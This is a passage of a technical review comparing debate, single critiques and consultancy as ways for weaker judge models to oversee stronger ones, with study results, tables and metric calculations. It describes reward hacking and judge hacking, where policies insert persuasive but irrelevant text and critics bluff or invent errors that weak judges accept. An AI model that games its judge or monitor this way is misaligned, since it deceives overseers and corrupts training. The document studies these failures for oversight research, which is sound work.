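None of these comparisons trained a policy on the judge's verdicts, and the more accurate judge may not give the more useful rewards. For example, a judge that accepts everything an open consultant says is right 84% of the time if the consultant is. But it gives every answer the same reward, so the consultant has nothing to learn from. A debate judge that is right only 70% of the time could be far more useful for training, because it rewards right answers more than wrong ones, on average.

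Training also changes the arguments debaters make. The models that Kenton and colleagues used had already been trained to be honest, which may have weakened their arguments for wrong answers. Rewarding a debater for winning could remove that weakness. If the judge in the earlier example then picked the right side 60% of the time instead of 70%, the reward advantage of a right answer would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, the same as with the untrained consultant. Training could equally improve the arguments for right answers more, which would increase that advantage.

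Kenton and colleagues tested better debaters for hints of what training would do. Picking the best of four drafts did not significantly improve judge accuracy, and neither did extra rounds. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, mainly when the judge could not see the article. Khan and colleagues had found a larger benefit from persuasive debaters, but only when the judge depended on the debaters for the text.

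Under Roger's proposal, the consultant would also change, learning to choose whichever answer it could make most convincing. Whether that was usually the right answer would depend on the judge. To compare the two procedures, a developer would have to train one policy with an opponent and another without one, using the same judge for both.

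## A single critique in place of a full debate

A judge may need only one critique instead of a full debate. In this procedure, which takes less compute, the policy writes an answer, another model call writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both before giving a verdict. Nobody replies to the critic. For the hospital program, the critic would read the code and the policy's security review, then write whether it agrees with the review and why. If the verdict becomes the reward, this procedure differs from RLAIF with a lone judge only in adding the critique.

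The use of single critiques predates the experiments on debate between language models. As Elasky and colleagues recount, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code written by models. The critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it was unclear whether critics would keep up as models improved.

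### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a debate helps a weak judge more than a single critique does. In each of five pairs, a stronger model wrote both the answers and the critiques, and a weaker model from the same developer judged them. Three pairs worked on 976 programming contest problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The other two used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The stronger models solved 61–74% of the problems on their own, and the judges solved 13–65%. The judges could see the whole problem and the whole answer.

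Each judge worked under four conditions. It saw the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence (open consultancy), the answer with a single critique, or a full debate. The full debate added two rounds after the critique, and both models spoke at the same time in each round.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight even if one kind is more common. For each kind of answer, F1 is:

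F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The lone judge in the opening example accepted 54 of 60 right reviews and 8 of 40 wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.89 for right reviews and 0.82 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.85. A judge that accepted all 100 reviews would be 60% accurate, but its F1 for wrong reviews would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.38. Macro-F1 can also mislead because it depends on how often a judge accepts a review.

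The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The mathematics results come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026).

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
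| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On three of the five original pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7 points. The other two pairs showed no significant gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

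The choice of baseline matters in the mathematics results. All three judges did worse after reading the author's defence than with the answer alone, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy there comes from avoiding that harm. For the gpt-oss pair, a single critique beat consultancy by 4.5 points but was 2.3 points worse than no help.

For training, the more useful figure is again the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Adding a critique widened this gap by 37 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair on programming, 33 for Gemini and 25 for Opus, but barely changed it for the other two. The Qwen judge mostly stopped accepting wrong answers. The Opus judge, which had been rejecting many right answers, became less strict with a critique, accepting far more right answers and slightly more wrong ones.

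### When the judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it.

The critic-judge gap, which measures the first condition, is the macro-F1 of the critic's own agreements and disagreements minus the judge's macro-F1 on the answer alone. It was clearly positive for the three pairs that improved, slightly negative for gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair. A more obvious measure, whether the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict which pairs improved, because this was true of every stronger model.

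On one programming problem, the judge made good use of a critic. The task is to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The submitted program accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

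The gpt-oss judge failed at the same kind of check. For the input 0, a program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. The judges in the three successful pairs checked at least 78% of the time in every condition. Claude Opus read the transcripts and labelled whether the judge had checked, and no person had tested how reliable those labels were, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop for the gpt-oss judge.

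With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which condition matters, because both held on three pairs and both failed on the other two. The researchers' later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also casts some doubt on the second condition. They write that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic being better at classifying answers, while the judge is likely just "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong may have been harder, which would explain some of the difference.

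If judges do mostly copy the critic, the procedure is close to having the stronger model grade work like its own. This is harmless while the critic has no incentive to mislead, but it would be a serious weakness if the critic were trained with rewards based on the judge's verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic-judge gap on a small set of labelled questions before relying on critiques. A developer can do this for programming problems with hidden tests. For questions that nobody can check, the developer would have to measure the gap on easier questions and assume that the result carries over.

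### Replacing the judge instead

If the critic helps because it is better than the judge, a better judge should need it less. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the programming problems by keeping the same transcripts but replacing the Qwen judge with the larger model that had written the answers and critiques.

With the answer alone, the new, stronger judge scored 80.1 and the old one scored 66.1. With a critique, they scored 84.7 and 84.6. Switching to the stronger judge therefore raised the score about three quarters as much as giving the weaker judge a critique. The critique still added 4.6 points for the stronger judge, even though the same model served as both judge and critic. Full debate beat consultancy by only 3.3 points with this judge, and by a statistically insignificant 1.9 points when the judge also had the simpler prompt.

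The simpler prompt helped the smaller Qwen judge for a similar reason. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and to work through an example of its own. In one case, this led the judge to report a nonexistent bug in a correct program that both debaters had approved. Removing these instructions raised the judge's score from 66.1 to 74.6 when it saw only the answer, and left its score unchanged when it also saw a critique. Some of the critique's apparent benefit had therefore come from the original prompt making the judge worse without one. The same change lowered every score for the gpt-oss judge, partly because it began giving verdicts in a format the researchers' software could not read.

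A developer may reasonably choose not to use the strongest model as the judge, since that may be the model it wants to supervise. But a comparison between a judge who sees a critique and a judge working alone should include a lone judge with a well-tested prompt.

### What rebuttals add and cost

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on the three pairs where debate helped. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of questions. Rebuttals affected the smaller Qwen judge on programming more, changing 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but they did not improve its score.

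In this experiment, "rebuttals" means everything after the critic's opening statement. The critic reads the answer and reasons about it before the rounds begin, so its opening already contains its main objection. Judges seldom changed their minds, even in rounds where the debaters raised new points, which makes the result more surprising than if the rounds had mostly repeated that objection.

Replacing a full debate with a single critique roughly halved the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that models read and write). With the answer already written, a full debate on a puzzle used about 90,000 tokens with the Gemini models and cost $0.49, while a single critique with a verdict used 43,000 and cost $0.13. With the larger Qwen pair, a debate on a programming problem used 60,000 tokens and a single critique used 31,000. Some of these counts are estimates because providers do not always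 report a model's hidden reasoning.

A single critique also used fewer tokens than consultancy on all five pairs, or the same number after rounding. For the larger Qwen pair, it used 31,000 tokens, against 38,000 for consultancy, and scored 15 points higher. Its advantage over consultancy on the three successful pairs therefore cannot come from using more text. It did use more tokens than a judge given only the answer, which used 21,000 for the larger Qwen pair.

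### The two-consultant control

Elasky and colleagues used a different test of whether extra computation explains debate's advantage. They ran two consultants on each programming problem, and each consultant wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the other's. They report that this did not close the gap with debate, and give a difference of +0.021 (p = 0.24) for the larger Qwen pair.

The 0.021 in that sentence is the gain from adding a second consultant, not debate's lead over two consultants. A lead that small would mean that extra computation explained nearly all of debate's advantage. Macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.015 to +0.056. Debate scored 0.833 on almost the same problems, so even a gain at the top of that interval would leave two consultants about 0.08 behind. For the smaller Qwen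 pair, adding a consultant significantly lowered the score, from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

The researchers are right that a second consultant does not replace a critic. They also make the broader claim that the gain does not come from extra computation, but this does not follow from the test. The judge gave each consultant's answer a separate verdict, so the extra computation produced more answers to judge without adding a check on any one of them. A fairer control would use the critic's tokens on the same answer, for instance by letting the judge reason for longer or by combining several of its verdicts. The experiment did neither, and it tested two consultants only on the Qwen programming pairs. The researchers call the results preliminary.

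### Selecting answers as a stand-in for training

In all these results, judges read fixed sets of answers. A 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, comes closer to training, though it updates no model. It uses best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. As n grows, the selected answer gets higher scores from the judge, much as a trained policy's answers would.

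For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. In some runs it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged each answer with a single word, yes or no. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". With rebuttals, each question took more than 52,000 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500.

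Because all the samples already exist, the effect of selection can be calculated exactly. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom among N answers, best-of-n with replacement selects it with probability:

(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 answers, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Critiques are selected in the same way, except that the selection favours those that lower the answer's score. The researchers first calculate each answer's expected score against the critic, then use those scores to select among the answers.

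Suppose the judge scores a wrong review of the hospital program at 0.9 and a right one at 0.8, so selection without a critic favours the wrong review. One critique of the wrong review lowers its score to 0.8, and another lowers it to 0.3. For the right review, one critique lowers the score to 0.75 and another to 0.65. The wrong review now scores 0.55 on average and the right one 0.70, so selection favours the right review. If the critic gets two draws and keeps the more damaging critique, the average scores fall to about 0.43 and 0.68. The second draw makes the critic more effective but does not change the policy's accuracy, because the right review was already ahead.

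Arcadia Alignment found something similar in its main experiment, which used 28 questions: programming problems, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in the formal language Lean. When the researchers selected answers using the judge alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose, which is known as judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic stopped the judge hacking on the programming problems and raised accuracy on the proofs. Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

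The researchers also gave the policy as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used. This improved its answers and worked better than debate on the Lean proofs, but debate still did better on programming and the puzzles. In a separate test on programming, they let the judge reason before each verdict and averaged eight verdicts. The lone judge then selected better answers, but the extra rounds of debate still helped more. This test is closer to the control that the study by Elasky and colleagues lacked, and it supports their claim that a critic contributes more than additional computation by the judge.

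### One critique or fifty

With the ordinary critic in this experiment, each answer's score was the average over all 50 of its critiques, so luck in any one of them mattered little. According to a follow-up comment under the Arcadia Alignment study, averaging over more critiques raised accuracy a great deal, but using the same critiques to find the most damaging one helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

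The study supports using critiques written without an incentive to win, but it does not show that one critique per answer is enough. Training a policy on many answers and critiques might average out some of the errors, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but this would require more updates.

The effect of selecting critiques was weak overall and also varied between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they more often included an input on which the program failed. On another, even the best critiques included no such input, and selecting the most persuasive ones made the policy less accurate.

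One of the successful critiques shows that a critic can persuade the judge with wrong arithmetic. The problem asks how many moves a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, an incorrect program gave 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and called the program's answer accidentally correct. In a stronger one, the critic insisted that the right number was 4, and the judge's score for the program fell from 0.59 to zero. The correct number is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach a neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. The critic had picked an input that proved the program wrong, but its own answer was wrong too. The judge was limited to one word, so it had no room to redo the calculation.

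Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that training the critic is useless. The estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, and a critic might need to improve only after the policy has learned to get past an ordinary one. The group calls success under best-of-n selection necessary, though not sufficient, for a procedure to work in training. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a trained critic might help only at that later stage. Selection can choose only among outputs the original model already produces, while reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that was initially very rare. It can also teach the model one trick that fools the judge on every question, which selecting answers to each question separately would not reveal.

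### Why the studies disagree about rebuttals

In the Arcadia Alignment study, a round of rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles, whereas Elasky and colleagues found no effect on similar tasks. The critics' instructions probably explain part of the difference. Arcadia forbade its critic to concede, so the critic attacked right answers as well as wrong ones, and the judge needed a rebuttal to tell which criticisms were valid. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with a right answer, which left nothing to rebut.

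Rebuttals can also do harm. On the Lean proofs, they made the judge more willing to accept answers, but the selected answers became less accurate. When a proof was faulty, its author could apparently talk the judge out of a valid objection.

### A critic that may agree

The commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* who wanted adversarial tests said that a procedure whose critic may agree with the other model is a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted this but described rewards that could make the procedure a game. If the two models disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both get nothing when they are right and lose when they are wrong.

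In training, the judge would have to decide who was wrong, and this changes when a critic should object. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the judge would reject an answer 20% of the time if the critic agreed with it. The critic's average score for agreeing is then −0.2. Objecting gives a higher average score only if the judge would believe the objection more than 40% of the time. In a zero-sum game where the critic's score is the share of verdicts against the answer, the critic should object whenever the chance of being believed exceeds 20%.

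An objection that the judge would believe 30% of the time is therefore worth making in the zero-sum game, but not in the game where the opponent may agree. Leaving the objection out helps the judge if it is false, but if it is true and hard to follow, the judge loses the only warning it would have had. Letting the opponent agree thus reduces spurious objections, but it also means the opponent stays silent about errors that the judge struggles to see, which are the ones a developer most needs an opponent to point out.

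Without any training, critics were more inclined to approve than to object. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, they endorsed a wrong answer on 7–20% of problems. They objected to a right answer on fewer than 2% of the puzzles and 3–11% of the programming problems, where it is easier to give a convincing but false account of what a program does. Rewarding critics for finding errors might stop them from endorsing wrong answers, but it might also make them object to more right ones.

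### Rebuttals that change no verdict

Elasky and colleagues limit their finding about rebuttals to judging finished answers. They say later speeches could still help in training, for example by giving the models more varied attempts to learn from, even if they don't change the verdicts.

There is also reason to expect the verdicts to change. The critics in these experiments had nothing to gain from a false objection, so the policy seldom needed to defend itself. In one exception, a critic misread a correct program by skipping the line that updates a counter, and the policy replied by pointing to that line. If critics were trained to win, such objections might become common, and a judge that read only the critique would then penalise correct answers. The rebuttals that seemed redundant would become the policy's only defence, particularly if the judge was weak. The best-of-n results hint at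 this, since choosing stronger critiques seemed to help only for programming with both a critique and a rebuttal.

A developer can separately choose whether to train the critic or keep it frozen and train only the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained policies against a model judge and found that adding an opponent reduced judge hacking.

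## Training against a judge, with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues trained policies on mathematics problems with and without an opponent, using the same frozen judge in both cases. Most earlier training experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could not show whether a policy learned to give better answers.

### The training procedures

The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of them and used the other half, the validation set, to measure progress. They compared four procedures:

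- With a lone judge, the generator writes a solution, and the judge reads the problem and the solution.
- With a critique, the critic reads the solution and comments on it before the judge decides.
- With a critique and a rebuttal, the generator also replies to the critic before the judge decides.
- With RLVR, a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

Kenton and colleagues call both procedures with a critic "debate", so their main result concerns a single critique rather than a long exchange. This critic learns from winning and losing, unlike the critics Elasky and colleagues tested. The generator's reward is r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. A rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution it defends.

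One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. It reasons before each turn, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning. For each problem, the training software picks a turn at random and plays the game once up to that point. It then samples several versions of the chosen turn, plays each one to the end, and trains the model on their scores. When the game has a solution and one critique, about half of each batch trains the model to write solutions and the rest trains it to write critiques. If a rebuttal is added, each of the three turns gets about a third of the batch.

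The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

### Measuring the judge and the gain

To track the judge during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong answers that it accepts and TN the number that it rejects. Then:

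MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In the opening example of 100 program reviews, the judge initially accepts 54 of 60 right reviews and 8 of 40 wrong ones. The MCC is (54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38), or 0.71. Once the policy writes reviews that the judge accepts 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, the MCC falls to 0.

The MCC is closely related to the average extra reward for a right answer. The two are equal if the number of answers the judge accepts matches the number that are right. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

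To measure the gain in policy accuracy, they report the performance gap recovered. This is the share of the distance between the lone judge and RLVR that debate covers. Peak validation accuracy was 72.63% with a lone judge, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with RLVR, so:

performance gap recovered = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

The gain behind this percentage is only about two points, and the whole gap is less than five, so small changes in accuracy can change the percentage a lot. If the true value of debate's peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 73.69%, debate would recover only 23% of the gap. The RLVR figure comes from a single run. If its true value were at the bottom of its own interval, 75.85%, the same two-point gain would be 66% of the gap.

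### Accuracy after the peak

More importantly, after the peak, the reward with a lone judge kept rising while the MCC and the policy's accuracy fell. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Comparing peaks hides this difference because it takes each run at its best step, which a developer without the correct answers could not identify.

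The transcripts changed in ways that fit these measurements. By 30% of the way through training with a lone judge, about 90% of solutions contained text that could sway the judge but had no bearing on the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop the same habits, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

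The win rate could stay steady while both players keep changing strategy without improving. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched generators with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues described in 2018.

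Learning to convince a judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger with RLVR than with a judge, and it grew when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data. They attribute this to the judge making similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If they are right, a policy that learns to exploit the judge on a few problems may soon exploit it on most problems.

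### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then rarely solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. The policy exploited this judge faster, and results differed clearly between the procedures. Both the MCC and policy accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with the judge alone.

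In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, rebuttals showed no benefit. With the weakened judge, the trained critic often bluffed and the judge often believed it, so the generator needed a chance to reply. With the rebuttal, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and one critique.

The generator also became more aggressive, so the rebuttals were not exemplary. Kenton and colleagues call the result only tentatively positive. The judge reached better verdicts even though neither player learned to argue as the researchers had hoped.

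### Training against the prompt

In another set of runs, the generator was prompted to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower than in the corresponding runs with normal prompts but eventually reached a similar peak. Debate again kept the judge more reliable than training without a critic did.

Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors and the judge accepted them, which lowered the MCC. Training did not correct this behaviour, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with normal prompts.

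Kenton and colleagues suspect that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win. They describe the test as mild. A model can ignore a prompt with little penalty, but one that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently.

Instructing a critic to be honest does little if training rewards it with 1 − r. The critic's default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that affected the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A second prompt, which told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour.

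### Simpler methods that did not help

Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to make a lone judge harder to exploit. In one, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it thought was better. That solution earned a reward of 1, and the other earned 0. They hoped seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. But the policy exploited the judge faster than it did in ordinary lone-judge training with the same number of judgments.

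In the other, the generator had to split its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics.

These failures show that the lone judge was not trivial to improve, but they leave many simpler options untested. Two of these options are updating the judge's reward model and limiting how far the policy can move. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than either to keep working with stronger models, but they report no experiments with them.

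The most relevant alternative to training an opponent is a frozen critic, which still provides an extra check. In preliminary experiments, debate with frozen critics did no better than a judge alone, and sometimes did worse. The same was true of debate that allowed draws. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential.

That conclusion goes further than the reported evidence, which includes no accuracy figures for the frozen critics and no details about which models were used or how carefully the setup was tuned. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic was enough to stop judge hacking on programming problems when it selected among existing answers. Both findings could be right if a fixed critic works on the original model's answers but fails once training has changed them.

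To examine what limits the critic, Kenton and colleagues also froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict. It had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

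### Word limits on the critic

Debate training also produced judge hacking in preliminary runs where the critic could write as much as it liked. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

Their solution was to limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduce the reward of any player that went over. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

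A critic may need only fifty words to point out a missing length check in the hospital program, but explaining a flaw that involves several functions in different parts of the code could take far more. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their length limits could prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors even when a longer explanation would help the judge.

The benefit therefore came from combining an opponent with restrictions the researchers found by trial and error. The solutions had no comparable word limit in any of the main runs, including those with a lone judge. A fair comparison would put as much effort into finding rules that protect the lone judge.

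### Slower training as a rival explanation

The runs with and without a critic also differed in their training setup. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, because training two players together was otherwise unstable. Also, only about half of each debate batch trained the model to write solutions.

As a rough illustration, suppose the generator's progress is proportional to both the learning rate and the number of solutions it trains on. Eight steps of debate would then produce as much progress as one step with a lone judge. A policy that changes this slowly might also take much longer to find the judge's weaknesses, whether or not it has an opponent.

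The most direct control would be to train with a lone judge at the learning rate used for debate. Kenton and colleagues report no such run, so we cannot tell how much of the lasting accuracy came from the critic and how much from smaller updates.

Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Debate's accuracy plateaued after about 40% of the steps and stayed there. If debate only delayed judge hacking, accuracy would more likely have kept rising and then fallen. But smaller updates can sometimes let a model settle at a higher accuracy, so the plateau does not rule out slower training as the whole explanation.

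The results with the weakened judge are also inconclusive, because the procedures that kept the judge most reliable also trained the solutions most slowly. Training with a lone judge was spent entirely on solutions, compared with half of training with a critique and a third with a rebuttal. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by matching the learning rate and the number of solutions across procedures, then continuing to train with the lone judge long enough to see whether accuracy eventually falls.

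The three lone-judge runs differed only in their random seeds, while the four debate runs used three different word limits and, in one case, a different critic prompt. Kenton and colleagues combined the debate runs after checking that they behaved similarly and varied about as much as the lone-judge runs. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because answers to the same question are not independent.

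Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, and more complicated software. Using one model for both roles halves the memory needed, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. The model a developer would use for its answers has also spent half its training learning to win as a critic, and Kenton and colleagues did not test whether this affects its honesty elsewhere.

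### A rising policy and a failing judge

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate training raised policy accuracy while the critic learned to exploit the judge. The policy, an open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered problems from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition questions, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates. One form of debate had a solution and a critique, and the other added a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic.

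Accuracy rose with every procedure. With the small judge, both forms of debate reached a final accuracy between those of training without a critic and RLVR. When another copy of the Qwen model judged, the procedures' results were hard to distinguish because this judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start. The comparison used one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for training without a critic.

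In the longer debates, the small judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The policy kept improving despite this.

This is possible because training compares several answers to the same question. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. It judges only about 28 answers correctly, and its MCC is 0.12. Right answers still receive 0.08 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them, although the signal is weak and random noise could easily hide it.

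Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen policy had little left to learn on these problems and that its developers had artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Also, when problems are so easy that nearly every solution is right, an honest critic can rarely win, and false objections become the critic's main source of reward.

The restrictions on the critic probably mattered too. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, far more than the 50 to 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed. Their critic dominated when it had no word limit, and it misled their weakened judge even with the limit. On this point the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both, a critic trained to win exploited a judge that could not resist it.

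Letting the critic speak last may have worsened the problem in the Qwen experiment. It cannot be the whole cause, because the critic also spoke last in the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge remained reliable.

### Earlier experiments with assigned answers

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 had already trained debaters, but each debater defended an assigned answer to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

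That experiment trained the judge on correct answers alongside the debaters, so the gain may have come mostly from a better judge. More skilful debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Each debater also gave only one statement, without seeing its opponent's, so neither could rebut the other.

A group at New York University then tested how much the interaction between debaters mattered. In *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), samarnesen describes a baseline called double consultancy. Two consultants, each trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads both arguments together. In one-turn debates, this was about as accurate as using models trained to debate (p = 0.38). Judging the two arguments separately and averaging the results was less accurate.

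Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, extended the comparison to two turns. They trained models based on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had adjusted to match human judgments, partly because the original agreed with consultants too readily.

Debate training made the judge four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants had no clear effect. Averaged over all stages of training, judge accuracy was as follows:

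| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, and seven of those came from having the judge read two consultants together, even though neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Rebuttals contributed little, and one-turn debates were as accurate as two-turn debates. Most of the benefit came from having a case for each answer, which does not require the models to compete.

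Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training, while consultants seemed to quote less. When Arnesen and colleagues switched to a different judge, debaters that had done well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. This suggests that consultants had learned more tricks specific to one judge, which fits the later finding that an opponent reduces judge hacking.

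### Retraining the judge instead

If a policy learns to exploit a fixed judge's errors, a developer could retrain the judge as those errors appear. Experiments with images have compared this approach with debate in a much simpler setting.

The original debate paper by Irving and colleagues included a game in which two players chose a few pixels of an image to reveal, and a judge had to classify the image from those pixels alone. The experiment compared debate to revealing random pixels, but not to having a single player choose them all.

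A 2026 version added that comparison. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one player named a class, such as a digit or a type of clothing, and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The players were search programs that found the best moves against the judge, so they needed no training.

The judge learned to classify images from four random cells and was then frozen. The table shows how often the player named the right class, which corresponds to policy accuracy. "Whitened" images lack the simple statistical differences between classes. The last column gives the accuracy of averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four cells, without a player.

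| Images | Consultancy | Debate, four turns | Average over all sets of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.4 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| Digits, whitened | 72.0 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| Clothing | 72.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Clothing, whitened | 50.6 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Objects and animals | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Objects and animals, whitened | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.4 |

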